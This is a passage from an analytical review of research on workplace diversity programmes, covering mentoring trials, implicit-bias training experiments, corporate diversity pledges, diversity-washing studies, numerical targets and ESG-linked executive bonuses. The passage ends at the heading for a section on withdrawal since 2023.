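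Dobbin and Kalev's data to 2002 cover the symbolic structures that Edelman described. Written diversity policies were followed by no gains for any group. Complaints procedures were followed by losses for most groups, and training had mixed results. Of the four, only an equal opportunity office, in the form of a diversity manager, was followed by broad gains. An outsider who checked that an employer had all four would have learned little about its promotions.

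Employers also tended to choose the weaker programmes. In *Research: The Most Common DEI Practices Actually Undermine Diversity*, Sitzmann, Schwartz and Stansifer (2024) found a correlation of −0.48 between how common a practice was and how well it worked, using 16 practices from the same data. With so few practices, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6% of the time, and they graded how common each practice was on only a three-step scale. Still, three of the most common practices were performance evaluations, grievance procedures and training, which employers can also point to in court.

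### Later years and remaining doubts

*Getting to Diversity* expanded the original sample to 806 workplaces, added more programmes to the model and followed workplaces to 2015. Each table cell gives the percentage change in the odds up to 2002 and then up to 2015.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | +16, +12 | +19, +16 | +8, +5 |
| Diversity manager | +9, +11 | +12, +11 | +18, +9 |
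| Numerical goals for the workforce | +4, +1 (n.s.) | +1 (n.s.), −4 | +4, +6 |
| Mentoring | 0 (n.s.), +6 | +15, +17 | +4 (n.s.), +7 |

Task forces and diversity managers still did well, and numerical goals did least for women. The extension to 2015 is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers had no information on programmes adopted after the original survey, so a workplace that created its first task force in 2005 counts as having none. The later figures therefore mostly test whether the gains from older programmes lasted.

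The biggest remaining doubt is that employers choose when to adopt a programme. The workplace effect removes stable differences between employers, but it can't separate the effect of a task force from that of a new chief executive who sets one up and also starts promoting women. The researchers looked for signs of change two and three years before each adoption and found nothing that altered the results, but this check would miss a chief executive who did both in the same year. They got similar results when they analysed only employers that adopted a given programme at some point. Early adopters did not gain more than later ones, though one might have expected them to if the later ones were only copying.

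The share of managers is also a proxy, and task forces and diversity managers answer for it, so they have more reason than anyone else to get supervisors retitled as managers. Few workplaces showed the sudden jump that mass retitling would cause, and leaving them out didn't change the results, but this check would miss gradual retitling. The share also doesn't distinguish senior managers from junior ones. Dobbin and Kalev report that, after the EEO-1 form began to separate the two, workplaces with more women and minorities in lower management also had more of them at the top. This doesn't show that the people promoted by these programmes rose any further.

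The estimated effect of mentoring depends on the analysis. For the same years, the 2006 study found a 24% gain for Black women and the 2022 study found 15%. Much of the gain came from two industries, chemicals and electronics, where the odds rose by 51% for Black women, 34% for Black men and 28% for white women. In other industries, Black women gained 6%, and white women and Black men had no significant gain, though Hispanic and Asian women still gained nearly 20%. Dobbin and Kalev's figures cannot show whether mentoring works better in chemicals and electronics or whether the employers there that chose it were already changing.

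### The economists' lottery

Assigning mentoring by lottery removes the problem that people who choose it may differ from those who don't. In 2004 the American Economic Association began running two-day workshops for women early in their academic careers, when universities decide whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. Groups of four or five met one or two senior women in their field, who spent about an hour on each participant's research. More than 80 women applied for each of the first workshops, more than could attend, so the organisers sorted them by field, chose participants by lottery, and told everyone they had done so.

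Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported the early results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* After one year, there was little difference between participants and the women who were not selected in the draw. After five years, the 2004 participants had three more publications and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal. That first group had only 79 women. In the 2006 round, every applicant from a top-ten department was selected by chance, which gave the participants an advantage from the start. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the first group's five-year advantage was 2.7 publications and 20 percentage points. It was still too early to draw conclusions about tenure.

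Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 women from six workshops for between 4 and 14 years. Of the 163 who lost their first draw, 28 got into a later workshop, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. The researchers therefore compared the women by the result of their first draw and scaled up the difference to account for those who got in later. The last column gives the 95% range, calculated from the published standard errors.

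| Outcome in 2018 | Average | Effect of attending | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or on the path to tenure | 74% | +11 points | 0 to +22 |
| Tenured at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points | +1 to +17 |
| Tenured at an unranked institution | 19% | −12 points | −22 to −2 |
| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5 points | −17 to +6 |
| Working outside universities | 23% | −10 points | −20 to +1 |

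The workshops seem to have kept women in academic careers and moved some of them to more prestigious institutions. A count of tenured women alone would have shown no effect. The third row largely explains this, since the gain at the top institutions came with a similar loss at the unranked ones. By subtraction, participants were also about 16 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track but not yet tenured, so a later count might look better or worse. The ranges are wide, and the figures include the researchers' correction of an error in their data.

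Participants published about 1.6 more papers before their tenure decision, which accounts for only part of the tenure gain. Ginther and Na found in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* that participants also had three more coauthors by then, so the workshops may have worked partly by introducing people to each other. All of these women had applied to take part, so the trial provides no evidence about those who didn't apply.

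### Mentors for new sales agents

*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes an experiment that did include people who did not want a mentor. The participants were 591 new sales agents at a Utah call-centre company that sold television and internet subscriptions in 2019. The company hired them in 52 groups. In 21 groups, it assigned mentors at random without asking who wanted one. In the other 31, it asked who was interested and assigned mentors at random among those who said yes. Mentors were experienced colleagues without authority over the new agents. Each pair was to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks.

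In the groups where nobody had a choice, mentored agents brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than agents without a mentor. Nearly half of the improvement lasted through the first six months. Over that time, the company gained $536,000 in revenue from a programme that cost $97,000. Among volunteers, mentored agents did no better than those randomly left without a mentor.

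The 17% who declined sold 23 to 30% less than volunteers without a mentor. New agents with low hiring-interview scores were the most likely to decline, and similar agents in the compulsory groups gained the most from a mentor. An earlier version of the paper, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021), concluded that this was the most likely reason for the difference between the two schemes.

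Who volunteered can't fully explain the difference between the compulsory and optional programmes. If volunteers gained nothing, the entire 19% average gain would have to come from the 17% who would have declined, and their sales would have to rise, on average, by more than an average agent's total sales. The published version attributes only about a third of the difference to who volunteers. It suggests that much of the rest came from how the company presented the scheme, since agents in the compulsory groups were more likely to meet their mentors. Agents may have seen an optional programme as less important.

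The economists who volunteered for mentoring gained from it, so the call-centre result isn't a general rule about volunteers. The economists had to submit an application and a piece of research for a scarce place, while the sales agents only had to say on their first day that they were interested. The call-centre experiment also measured sales among new staff over a few months, so it doesn't show whether mentors help anyone get promoted or whether compulsory mentoring would change who becomes a manager.

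### What a count of mentoring pairs shows

Companies often report how many staff have a mentor. In the call centre, 127 of 264 agents in the compulsory groups got one (48%), as did 155 of 327 in the voluntary groups (47%). The two schemes would have looked equally successful in a report on participation, although the compulsory scheme raised sales by 19% and the voluntary one had no measurable effect.

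A company might compare staff who have mentors with staff who don't. If it gave a mentor to everyone who volunteered, it would see a large advantage that mentoring had not caused, because the call-centre volunteers outsold those who declined by 30 to 43% even without mentors. A careful trial among volunteers only could lead to the opposite mistake. In the call centre, such a trial would have shown no effect, and the company might have cancelled a scheme that paid for itself five times over when it was compulsory.

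A firm with fewer mentors than candidates can learn more with little extra effort, because it has to leave some people out anyway. It can draw lots, as the economists did, and compare the two groups' promotions, pay and departures several years later. It should also record whether the pairs met and who turned down a mentor, because the call centre's weakest sellers were among those who declined.

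## Bias training and what experiments found afterwards

Diversity training was one of the most common programmes in the 708 workplaces and had one of the weakest records. Yearly headcounts can't show why. Managers may have forgotten what they learned, or remembered it but not changed how they hired. Since 2017, researchers have followed courses inside a few large organisations closely enough to see at what stage the training stops having an effect. Most of these courses deal with implicit bias, meaning automatic associations, such as linking men with careers or Black people with crime, that can unintentionally affect a person's judgement.

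### From attendance to result

A bias course is supposed to work in steps. Employees attend, learn how bias works, come to care more about avoiding it and behave differently, and as a result other people are treated more fairly. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. As with other diversity metrics, the steps nearest the goal are the hardest to measure. Measuring whether people are treated more fairly requires recording thousands of decisions about them and working out what those decisions would have been without the course.

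Four large studies measured different outcomes of bias training. Chang, Milkman and colleagues tested an hour-long course on the salaried staff of a global organisation (*The mixed effects of online diversity training*, 2019). Chudy, Lai and Lisnek followed 3,764 American police officers for a month (*The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs*), and Worden, Najdowski and colleagues studied 14,471 police officers in New York (*Implicit Bias Training for Police*, 2024). Arslan, Chang and colleagues sent managers a short video just before they chose whom to interview (*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, 2025).

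| People trained | Knowledge | Attitudes and intentions | Behaviour | Result for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | – | Survey at the end of the course | Three workplace schemes, up to 20 weeks later | – |
| US police | Surveys the same day and a month later | Surveys the same day and a month later | Officers' own reports, a month later | – |
| New York police | Surveys the same day and 2–13 months later | Surveys the same day and 2–13 months later | Officers' own reports, 2–13 months later | Records of stops, arrests and force |
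| Hiring managers | – | – | Whom they shortlisted | Who got the job |

### An hour online

In early 2017, the organisation working with Chang and colleagues invited 10,983 employees to take a new course on inclusive leadership, and 3,016 of them, in 63 countries, started it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. Two versions explained stereotypes, gave employees a test of their own associations between gender and careers, and let them practise responding to workplace situations. One covered only gender and the other added race, age, sexual orientation and obesity, but their results differed little, so the researchers combined them. The third version was a placebo of the same length and style, about listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

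At the end of the course, employees who had learned about stereotypes gave more favourable answers than the placebo group on all three measures of attitudes to women. The differences were small, at 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. A rise of 0.15 would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Some of the difference may have been politeness, because these employees had just spent an hour learning which answers the course favoured.

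The researchers then measured behaviour without revealing any connection to the course. Over the following months, the organisation emailed staff about three new schemes. Employees could invite up to five colleagues for a mentoring chat over coffee, nominate a colleague for excellent work, and offer to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new recruit. The email randomly described the recruit as a man or a woman.

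Across all employees, the course made no significant difference to how many women they invited to coffee or nominated for excellent work, or to whether they preferred to talk to a man or a woman. The exceptions were mostly among the people the course was meant to help. Women in the United States invited about one more woman to coffee for every five who took the course, largely because they were seeking advice from senior colleagues. American employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues, but white employees did not. The researchers tested many subgroups, so some of these results could be due to chance, though the evidence for the increase in coffee invitations is fairly strong.

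Attitudes improved most outside the United States, where staff had been less supportive of women to begin with. Behaviour changed most in groups that were already supportive. So a short course may change how supportive staff behave, but only what sceptical staff say.

### A day in the classroom for police officers

The Anti-Defamation League, a nonprofit that campaigns against antisemitism and other prejudice, runs one of the more thorough courses for American police. It lasts a day, and pairs of trained instructors teach from an 80-page manual. Chudy and colleagues surveyed officers at 251 sessions between July 2019 and January 2021. Right after the course, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to counter it. A month later they still knew more, but the course had not durably raised their concern or their use of the strategies it taught.

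Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers' behavior, study finds* is a fair summary, but the study relied on officers' own answers. Officers could say they used a strategy they had forgotten, or behave differently without noticing. The New York trial used police records, which come closer to showing what happened on the street.

In 2018 the New York City Police Department began giving its 36,000 officers a one-day course called Fair and Impartial Policing. The department could not take all its patrol officers off the streets at once, so the researchers grouped precincts and other commands into ten clusters and randomly chose five to go first. All ten clusters took the course between May 2018 and April 2019, and in the meantime the researchers could compare officers who had taken it with officers who were still waiting. This is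 called a stepped-wedge design, and it adds little work if an organisation has to stagger the training anyway.

*The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and longer report on the same trial, also includes a survey of officers on the day of the course. Of those surveyed before the course, 33% agreed that stereotypes could influence them without their awareness, compared with 55% of those surveyed after it. In a later survey, 42% said they had not tried to apply the training in the past month, while 27% said they had often used its strategies. Only a tenth of the officers answered this later survey, and sceptics seem to have been overrepresented among them, so use of the training across the whole force may have been somewhat higher.

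If the course reduced bias on the street, Black and Hispanic people should have made up a smaller share of the people officers stopped, searched, arrested or used force against. In their 2024 article, Worden and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any type of enforcement.

In the earlier report, among officers who were not Black, the odds that an arrested person was Black rather than white rose by 4% after the course, with a 95% range of −3% to +11%. That excludes any substantial improvement. Stops were much rarer than arrests, so the estimate for them is less precise. The corresponding odds for stops fell by 14%, with a range of −35% to +13%, so the study could have missed a worthwhile effect.

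Even a perfect course might not have changed these figures. Worden and colleagues point out that no research directly links police officers' implicit bias to racial gaps in enforcement. Those gaps may come mostly from factors such as poverty, the preferences of people who make complaints, or the department's practices. The course was meant to help officers recognise their biases and learn skills for managing them, and the figures on recognition improved. Neither the department nor the firm that ran the course had named changed behaviour as an aim.

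### A video just before shortlisting

After the police study, Calvin Lai suggested in *Diversity Training*, an Association for Psychological Science article, that courses may need to focus on particular tasks in which officers are likely to discriminate and teach "super-tailored strategies" for those. Arslan and colleagues had tried something similar with hiring.

The researchers worked with a telecommunications and engineering company of about 100,000 employees that wanted more women and more foreign nationals, meaning people from outside the country where the job was. They randomly divided its roughly 7,500 managers into three groups. Managers in two of the groups got an email from senior executives when they were about to review job applications, with a link to a seven-minute video. One group's video asked managers to think about what their team lacked and to try to bring in someone with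 a background "that is currently underrepresented". The other group's video gave much the same advice as a way to build an effective team and did not mention diversity. The third group got no email.

Watching the video was voluntary. The researchers compared the groups on every job that managers advertised in the second half of 2022, whether or not the manager had watched it. This avoids comparing keen managers with reluctant ones. The results for women cover 10,433 openings, and those for foreign nationals cover only 7,759 because the company often didn't know an applicant's nationality.

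| Share of openings | No email | Change with the diversity video | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | 24.2% | +3.0 points | +0.8 to +5.3 |
| Woman hired | 16.6% | +1.6 points | −0.4 to +3.6 |
| At least one foreign national shortlisted | 20.1% | +2.7 points | +0.4 to +5.1 |
| Foreign national hired | 10.7% | +2.1 points | +0.3 to +4.0 |

The shares are low partly because 29% of openings went unfilled and count as hiring nobody. The results don't show that the video helped foreign nationals more than women, though they are usually summarized as showing that it got more foreign nationals hired but not more women. The two estimated gains in hiring are 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points, and their ranges overlap almost entirely. The evidence of a gain is better for foreign nationals, because only the range for women includes zero, but the researchers had planned only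 the analysis of women in advance.

Most of the effect came from the company's headquarters country, which had about 15% of the openings. There, the video raised the chance of hiring a woman by 5.8 percentage points and of hiring a foreign national by 10.6 points. Elsewhere the gains were 0.8 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the video fitted the culture of the headquarters country better, or that managers close to headquarters felt more pressure to conform.

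### Why the video may have done better

The video differed from the longer courses in several ways, and Arslan and colleagues can't say which of them mattered. Managers received it when they had applications in front of them, so they had little time to forget it. It was about one decision and told them what to look for. Two senior executives delivered it, so managers could guess that someone above them cared about the result, and in the 708 workplaces training did better where somebody was responsible for diversity. There is some evidence against timing, the most popular explanation. The company sent the video to each manager only once, so those who filled several jobs had watched it some time before the later openings, yet the effect was not significantly weaker for those openings.

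Part of the difference may come from measurement. Each opening ended in a recorded decision of the kind the video was about, so even a small change could show up. The police course was about everything an officer does, and its effect had to stand out from all the other things that determine whom officers arrest. Worden and colleagues compare detecting it to finding a needle in a haystack. To have some behaviour to count, Chang and colleagues had to rely on schemes the organisation had created for the study. These methods could miss slight improvements across many small interactions.

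The experiment also doesn't show whether the managers stopped overlooking good foreign applicants or started to favour foreign applicants because an executive had asked them to. The shortlists would look the same in both cases, but people who want employers to ignore nationality and sex would welcome the first change and object to the second. Arslan and colleagues accept that managers may have changed their criteria or simply complied.

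### What the company and the universities reported

The paper does not name the company, but Ericsson's blog post *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires?* describes what is almost certainly the same experiment, with the same consultancy and one of the same researchers. The post reports a "13% increase in women hires", with no margin of error. In the paper, the rise in women hired is 10% (1.6 percentage points on a base of 16.6%) and could be due to chance. The post appeared about six months before the paper, so the 13% may come from an earlier analysis.

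The researchers' universities were more careful with their numbers but also left out that the rise in women hired was not significant. Harvard Kennedy School cites the 12% rise in managers choosing women for interviews and quotes one of the researchers, a professor there, as saying that a low-cost measure like this "can have high impact". The University of Exeter's *Changes to diversity training lead to more inclusive recruitment* correctly gives the increases for shortlisted women and for foreign nationals, and opens by saying that such training can improve under-represented groups' chances of being hired. Someone who read only these accounts could easily conclude that more women had got jobs.

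The Anti-Defamation League helped pay for the study of its own course, and the study still found that most of the effect was gone within a month.

### Reviews of training in medicine and other professions

Eight American states require health workers to take implicit bias training as part of their continuing education. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies of this training published between 2003 and 2022. Although the training is meant to improve patient care, only five of the studies (6.5%) measured whether health workers behaved differently, and none measured whether patients were better off. Only seven used random assignment, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour.

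Many researchers instead ask people whether a course changed them. *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* followed up 119 academic clinicians and found that 42 of the 56 who replied (75%) thought the course had affected their teaching or practice. Those 42 were about a third of the original group. It is also hard for clinicians to know how they would have treated patients without the course.

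The most favourable trials tested "habit-breaking" training, which teaches people to treat bias as a habit they can unlearn. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a randomised trial with 91 undergraduates. The trained students became more aware of their own bias and more concerned about it, and eight weeks later they also showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with other ideas. Two larger trials confirmed the gains in awareness and concern. However, Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025) point out in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* that scores on this test poorly predict what people do.

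Merla and colleagues reviewed 38 studies that measured decisions, such as verdicts, grades, treatments and hires, made by professionals or people acting in those roles. Some studies tried to change the person through training, reminders or a change of perspective. Others changed how people made the decision, for example by having teachers grade with a detailed rubric or recruiters set the weight of each criterion before seeing any applications. Changing the process had a clear effect across the whole sample in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for trying to change the person.

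This is a good reason to prefer a rubric to a course, but the rubric's advantage may be smaller in practice. Most of the studies used simplified tasks, often with students or online volunteers, and 84% had no follow-up. Only two measures had a clear effect in real professional settings. One was a standard protocol for managing labour, which reduced caesareans among Black patients and improved their babies' health. The other was a police course of about 12 hours, different from New York's, in which officers practised in simulators with immediate feedback. They treated people better in real encounters, especially poorer people, and drew fewer complaints of discrimination over the next ten months. This kind of training requires simulators and skilled instructors.

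Changing the hiring process also has limits. In three studies, recruiters who had to list six candidates instead of three listed more women but did not choose more of them. Similarly, football teams interviewed more minority candidates without consistently hiring more.

Researchers helped design or select most of the courses in these trials. According to *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, for-profit companies or personnel staff often run the courses that employers use, and it is hard to know how well those courses reflect the science. An ordinary company's course may therefore do worse than the ones in the trials.

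### Does training provoke a backlash?

In the long-run workplace figures, some groups' share of managers fell after training, particularly after compulsory courses about the law. One explanation is that managers resent the courses and take it out on the people the courses are meant to help.

The experiments give little support to the idea that bias training generally backfires. Chang and colleagues found no sign of a backlash, though their participants had volunteered and already held fairly progressive views. The New York course is a better test because the department scheduled whole commands for it. Worden and colleagues found no evidence that it backfired, although their arrest figures are consistent with a small increase in the racial gap. Arslan and colleagues tested the idea more directly with the video that did not mention diversity. If talk of diversity had annoyed managers, this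 version should have worked better. It did no better on any measure and significantly worse at getting foreign women shortlisted.

Merla and colleagues describe exceptions in which warning mock jurors about implicit bias sometimes backfired, and others in which training against stereotypes led people to overcorrect. None of the large experiments tested a compulsory course on legal liability or followed promotions for years, the conditions under which the workplace figures showed declines. Those declines could still reflect resentment, or something else about the employers that chose such courses.

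### What a completion rate shows

A completion rate shows that an organisation gave staff certain information by a certain date. That has some uses. It can reveal that a course missed the managers who do most of the hiring, for example, and it makes it harder for an employee to claim not to have known a rule. But its relation to the effect of a course is loose:

effect on the whole group = share who take the course × average effect on those who take it

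The effect of bias training depends on how many people complete it and how much it changes their behavior. In the New York trial, more than 14,000 officers spent a day in class, but any change in their behavior was too small to detect.

The hiring video shows the opposite pattern. Arslan and colleagues estimate that it raised the chance of a woman being shortlisted by 3.0 points across all openings, and by 19.5 points where software recorded the manager playing it. The ratio of these estimates implies a recorded viewing rate of about 15%. The true rate was probably higher, because the software may have missed some viewers and a gain of 19.5 points from a seven-minute video is hard to believe. The email may also have affected managers who never clicked on the link. A company that compared the two programmes by their completion rates would keep the police course and drop the video.

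## Public diversity pledges and what companies did about them

Unlike a completion rate, which describes something that has happened, a pledge describes what a company says it will do, and outsiders may have to wait years to check it. American companies made many pledges after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. Some set targets for hiring or promoting people of colour by a future date. *Racial Targets* (Adediran, 2023) gives the example of Meta, which aimed to raise the representation of people of colour, including Black leaders, by 30% between 2020 and 2025. If that meant a relative increase, a group with 10% of the jobs would reach 13%.

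Most companies promised less than Meta did. Researchers who collected the racial justice statements of Fortune 500 companies wrote in The Akron Legal News that most of the companies had stayed silent or given weak, symbolic responses. One in five had pledged money or changes to practices such as hiring.

A company that broke a pledge risked little. American courts had dismissed nearly all lawsuits over broken diversity commitments because they considered the commitments "puffery", meaning statements too vague for an investor to rely on. Wells Fargo's settlements over its interview policy came later and were unusual.

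### Comparing talk with staffing

In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) tested whether companies that talk more about diversity also employ more women and minority staff. They define "diversity washing" as misrepresenting a company's commitment to diversity. Their data contain 47,334 yearly observations and cover nearly all listed American companies from 2008 to 2021.

The researchers took terms from online glossaries of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), then had assistants read sample sentences to find and remove terms that often meant something else. They counted the remaining terms in about 1.4 million documents that companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as annual reports and the proxy statements that shareholders get before a vote. The average company used about seven of these terms a year, and the median company used three.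 The average rose fivefold over the period, while staffing changed only modestly.

The staffing estimates used data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects online profiles and CVs and infers each person's sex and race from their name and location. The main measure was the share of a company's American staff who were women or not white, which averaged 58%.

Finally, they ranked all companies in each year from 1 to 100, once by talk and once by staffing:

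gap = talk percentile − staffing percentile

A company in the 90th percentile for talk and the 30th for staffing has a gap of +60. Baker and colleagues called any company with a gap above zero a "diversity washer" for that year.

This cutoff puts about half of all companies in the group every year, however honest they are, so the method can't show how common diversity washing is or whether it is increasing. One extra paragraph could also move a company far up the ranking, because companies in the middle fifth for talk averaged about four diversity words a year and those in the next fifth about eight.

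The gap between a company's ranking on diversity talk and its ranking on staff diversity is more useful for comparing groups of companies. Staff diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much companies talked about diversity. A company where women's share of staff was 16 percentage points higher used less than 3.5% more diversity words.

### What online profiles can get wrong

Some of that mismatch could come from errors in the staffing estimates. Office workers are more likely than warehouse workers to have an online profile. Revelio corrects for this by giving more weight to people in jobs where profiles are rare. If 90% of engineers have a profile, each engineer's profile counts as about 1.1 people. The weighting corrects the mix of jobs, but it assumes that people with profiles resemble colleagues in the same job who don't have one. Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouse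 workers and 100 of them have profiles. If 30% of those 100 are from minorities and 50% of the other 900 are, the estimate will be 30% when the true figure is 48%. Baker and colleagues reply that most of the debate is about well-paid office jobs, which profiles cover better.

Guessing race from names causes a different error. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname in a city are Black. The method counts each employee with that surname as half a Black employee, so an employer that hires only the white people with the surname gets the same estimate as one that hires only the Black people. This misses some of the discrimination that fairness researchers would most want to find, and it makes employers look more alike than they are.

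The combined measure also does not separate sex from race, so a company whose staff are 58% white women and 42% white men scores the same as one whose staff are 58% minority men and 42% white men. Baker and colleagues repeated their analysis for sex and race separately and got similar results.

Random errors in the estimates would weaken the measured link between talk and staffing, roughly as follows:

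measured share explained = true share explained × fraction of the differences in estimated staffing that are real

If only a fifth of the estimated differences between companies were real, staffing would still explain less than 5% of the variation in talk, so errors in the profiles probably don't explain why the two are weakly related. The label on any single company is much less reliable than this overall result. Researchers could check the estimates for federal contractors against the EEO-1 forms that the government released in 2023.

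### Better ratings and more penalties

Baker and colleagues then compared companies whose gap was positive with the others, adjusting for size, financial results, industry and year. Two of the outcomes were ratings by Refinitiv and Sustainalytics, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters for investors.

| Outcome | Companies with a positive gap, compared with others |
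|---|---|
| Refinitiv ESG rating | about 12% higher |
| Sustainalytics ESG rating | 1 to 2% higher |
| Shares held by sustainable investment funds | 0.06 percentage points more of the company |
| Odds of a penalty for discrimination | 38% higher |
| Odds of any employment penalty | 17% higher |
| Women and minorities among all staff, one year later | 0.07 points lower |
| Women and minorities among junior staff, one year later | 0.7 points lower |

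The researchers calculate that the difference in fund ownership is about a tenth of what such funds held in other companies, but these funds held less than 1% of the typical company. Only 2.6% of companies received a discrimination penalty in a given year, so the 38% difference in odds is small in absolute terms, at roughly 3.0% against 2.2%.

The penalties are also weak evidence that companies use talk to cover up discrimination. A company can have a positive gap because it talks a lot about diversity or because it employs few women and minorities, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Companies that employ few women and minorities may get more penalties whatever they write in their reports.

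The evidence on ratings is better. Baker and colleagues found that companies' ratings rose with how much they talked about diversity but had no discernible relation to how diverse their staff were. Rating firms ended up grading what companies published because they rely heavily on it and usually can't see staff records.

It's less clear that talking more improves a company's rating. Most of these results come from comparing different companies, and many stopped being significant in comparisons of the same company across years.

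Baker and colleagues also found no support in later staffing figures for a more generous explanation, that companies talk about diversity because they are about to improve it. The share of women and minorities fell slightly in the following two years, though the overall fall after one year was only about seven people in every 10,000. Companies with a positive gap were also more likely to have a diversity policy without a numerical target.

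### Hiring after a public controversy

A later study by three members of the same group, *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Larcker, McClure and colleagues, 2025), used a database of bad news about companies to find 1,293 reports of race or sex discrimination at 315 listed American companies between 2008 and 2022. For each company, it compared the year of a report and the next three years with the company's other years, allowing for industry trends. It again used Revelio's staffing estimates.

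| Outcome | Change after a controversy |
|---|---|
| Women and minorities among all new hires | +0.48 points |
| Among entry-level hires | +0.86 points |
| Among hires for executive jobs below the top team | −1.0 points |
| Among hires for the worst-paid types of job | +1.16 points |
| Among hires for the best-paid types of job | not significant |
| Women and minorities among staff who left | +0.43 points |
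| Diversity discussion in proxy statements | +17.6% |
| Diversity discussion in social responsibility reports | +16.1% |

Women and minorities made up about five more of every 1,000 people hired than before, and about four more of every 1,000 who left. They already accounted for 59% of new hires, so an outsider would hardly notice the difference. Companies also became slightly more likely to announce a diversity target, but those that increased their talk about diversity the most did not hire differently from the others.

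Publicity seems to have mattered more than the seriousness of the allegation. Companies hired more women and minorities after stories that reached major media or came with a fall in the share price. Hiring did not change significantly after the events that the database graded as most severe, many of which got little coverage.

Larcker and colleagues call their results descriptive because controversies don't happen to companies at random. A scandal may also discourage the applicants a company is trying to attract, so the company may have tried harder than a small rise in hiring suggests. But discouraged applicants wouldn't easily explain why the gains were in junior and low-paid jobs, where hiring is easiest, and not among executives.

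### Companies that announce numbers

A numerical target is easier to check than general talk about diversity. *Diversity targets* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that 180 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, published such a target between 2008 and 2020. A summary by Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, gives 108, apparently because staffing data existed for only 1,203 of the companies.

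Companies were more likely to announce a target if they had recently paid a penalty over an ESG matter, if the press covered them heavily, or if their chief executive earned many times the pay of the median employee. Companies that could meet a target more easily were also more likely to announce one. These companies were financially stronger, employed more manual workers, and had more women and minorities on their boards.

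Companies that set a target went on to employ more women and minorities, but the increase had started well before they announced it. Suppose women's share of a company's managers has risen by one percentage point a year and now stands at 30%, and the company promises to reach 33% in three years. If the trend continues, the company will keep this promise without doing anything new. The share would have to grow faster than before to be evidence that the promise had an effect.

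Targets were more credible when they were numerical, had a future date and covered ordinary staff. Companies with such targets had more women and minority staff than companies with other kinds of target. Wei Cai, one of the researchers, points out that if a target had no future date, a company could claim to have set it five years ago and not disclosed it. Investors can't tell such a goal from a description of the company's current staff.

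Cai and colleagues found that ESG ratings did not change when companies announced targets, which seems to conflict with the higher ratings reported in *Diversity Washing*. Both findings can be true if rating firms have long favoured large companies that publish a lot, and one more announcement makes little difference.

### Bonuses for meeting diversity goals

Some boards gave executives a financial reason to keep the promises. The best evidence on how this worked covers ESG goals in general, including diversity, workplace safety and emissions. For *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) read the 2023 proxy statements of the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest listed companies, and found that 315 of the companies tied some executive pay to ESG goals, nearly always through the annual bonus.

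The Deal's *ESG Comp* (2024) describes ESG pay as a very modest part of what chief executives earn. Apple's board, for instance, could raise or lower annual bonuses by up to 10% for ESG performance. According to Fortune (2025), it adjusted them by 7.5% in 2023 and made no adjustment in 2024, when bonuses had already reached their cap. If a bonus made up a fifth of an executive's total pay, a 10% adjustment to it would equal 2% of that total.

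Executives nearly always got the money. Among 247 companies that disclosed how their executives had done, the results were as follows.

| | ESG goals | Financial goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met every goal | 76% | 44% |
| Met at least one goal | 98% | 78% |

The first row alone could mislead, because a company with more goals is less likely to meet all of them. But the two rows together imply that companies met, on average, between 76% and 98% of their ESG goals and between 44% and 78% of their financial goals. These ranges barely overlap, so the ESG goals were almost certainly easier to meet.

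Badawi and Bartlett doubt that the executives were just very good at ESG, because companies that met all their ESG goals did not improve their ESG scores. That is weak evidence if the scores mostly reflect what companies publish. Stronger evidence is that executives missed fixed numerical goals more often than goals that the board judged at its discretion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, earned part of a bonus for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

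Goals for diversity alone were only a little easier to meet than financial ones. Herrera Lopez and Kim (2025), in *The Momentum of DEI Metrics in Incentive Programs*, found that S&P 1500 companies reached 73% of their diversity targets over four years, compared with 66% of their financial targets. They missed 5% of the diversity targets so badly that they paid no incentive, versus 12% of the financial ones.

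*Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) reports that written targets in executive pay are associated with better results for things companies can measure exactly, such as emissions. For vaguer aims, such as community engagement, leaving the judgement to the board worked as well or better. Representation is easy to count, so a written target might work there too, although the legal ban on choosing people by race or sex limits what an American executive can do to earn the bonus.

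### The withdrawal since 2023

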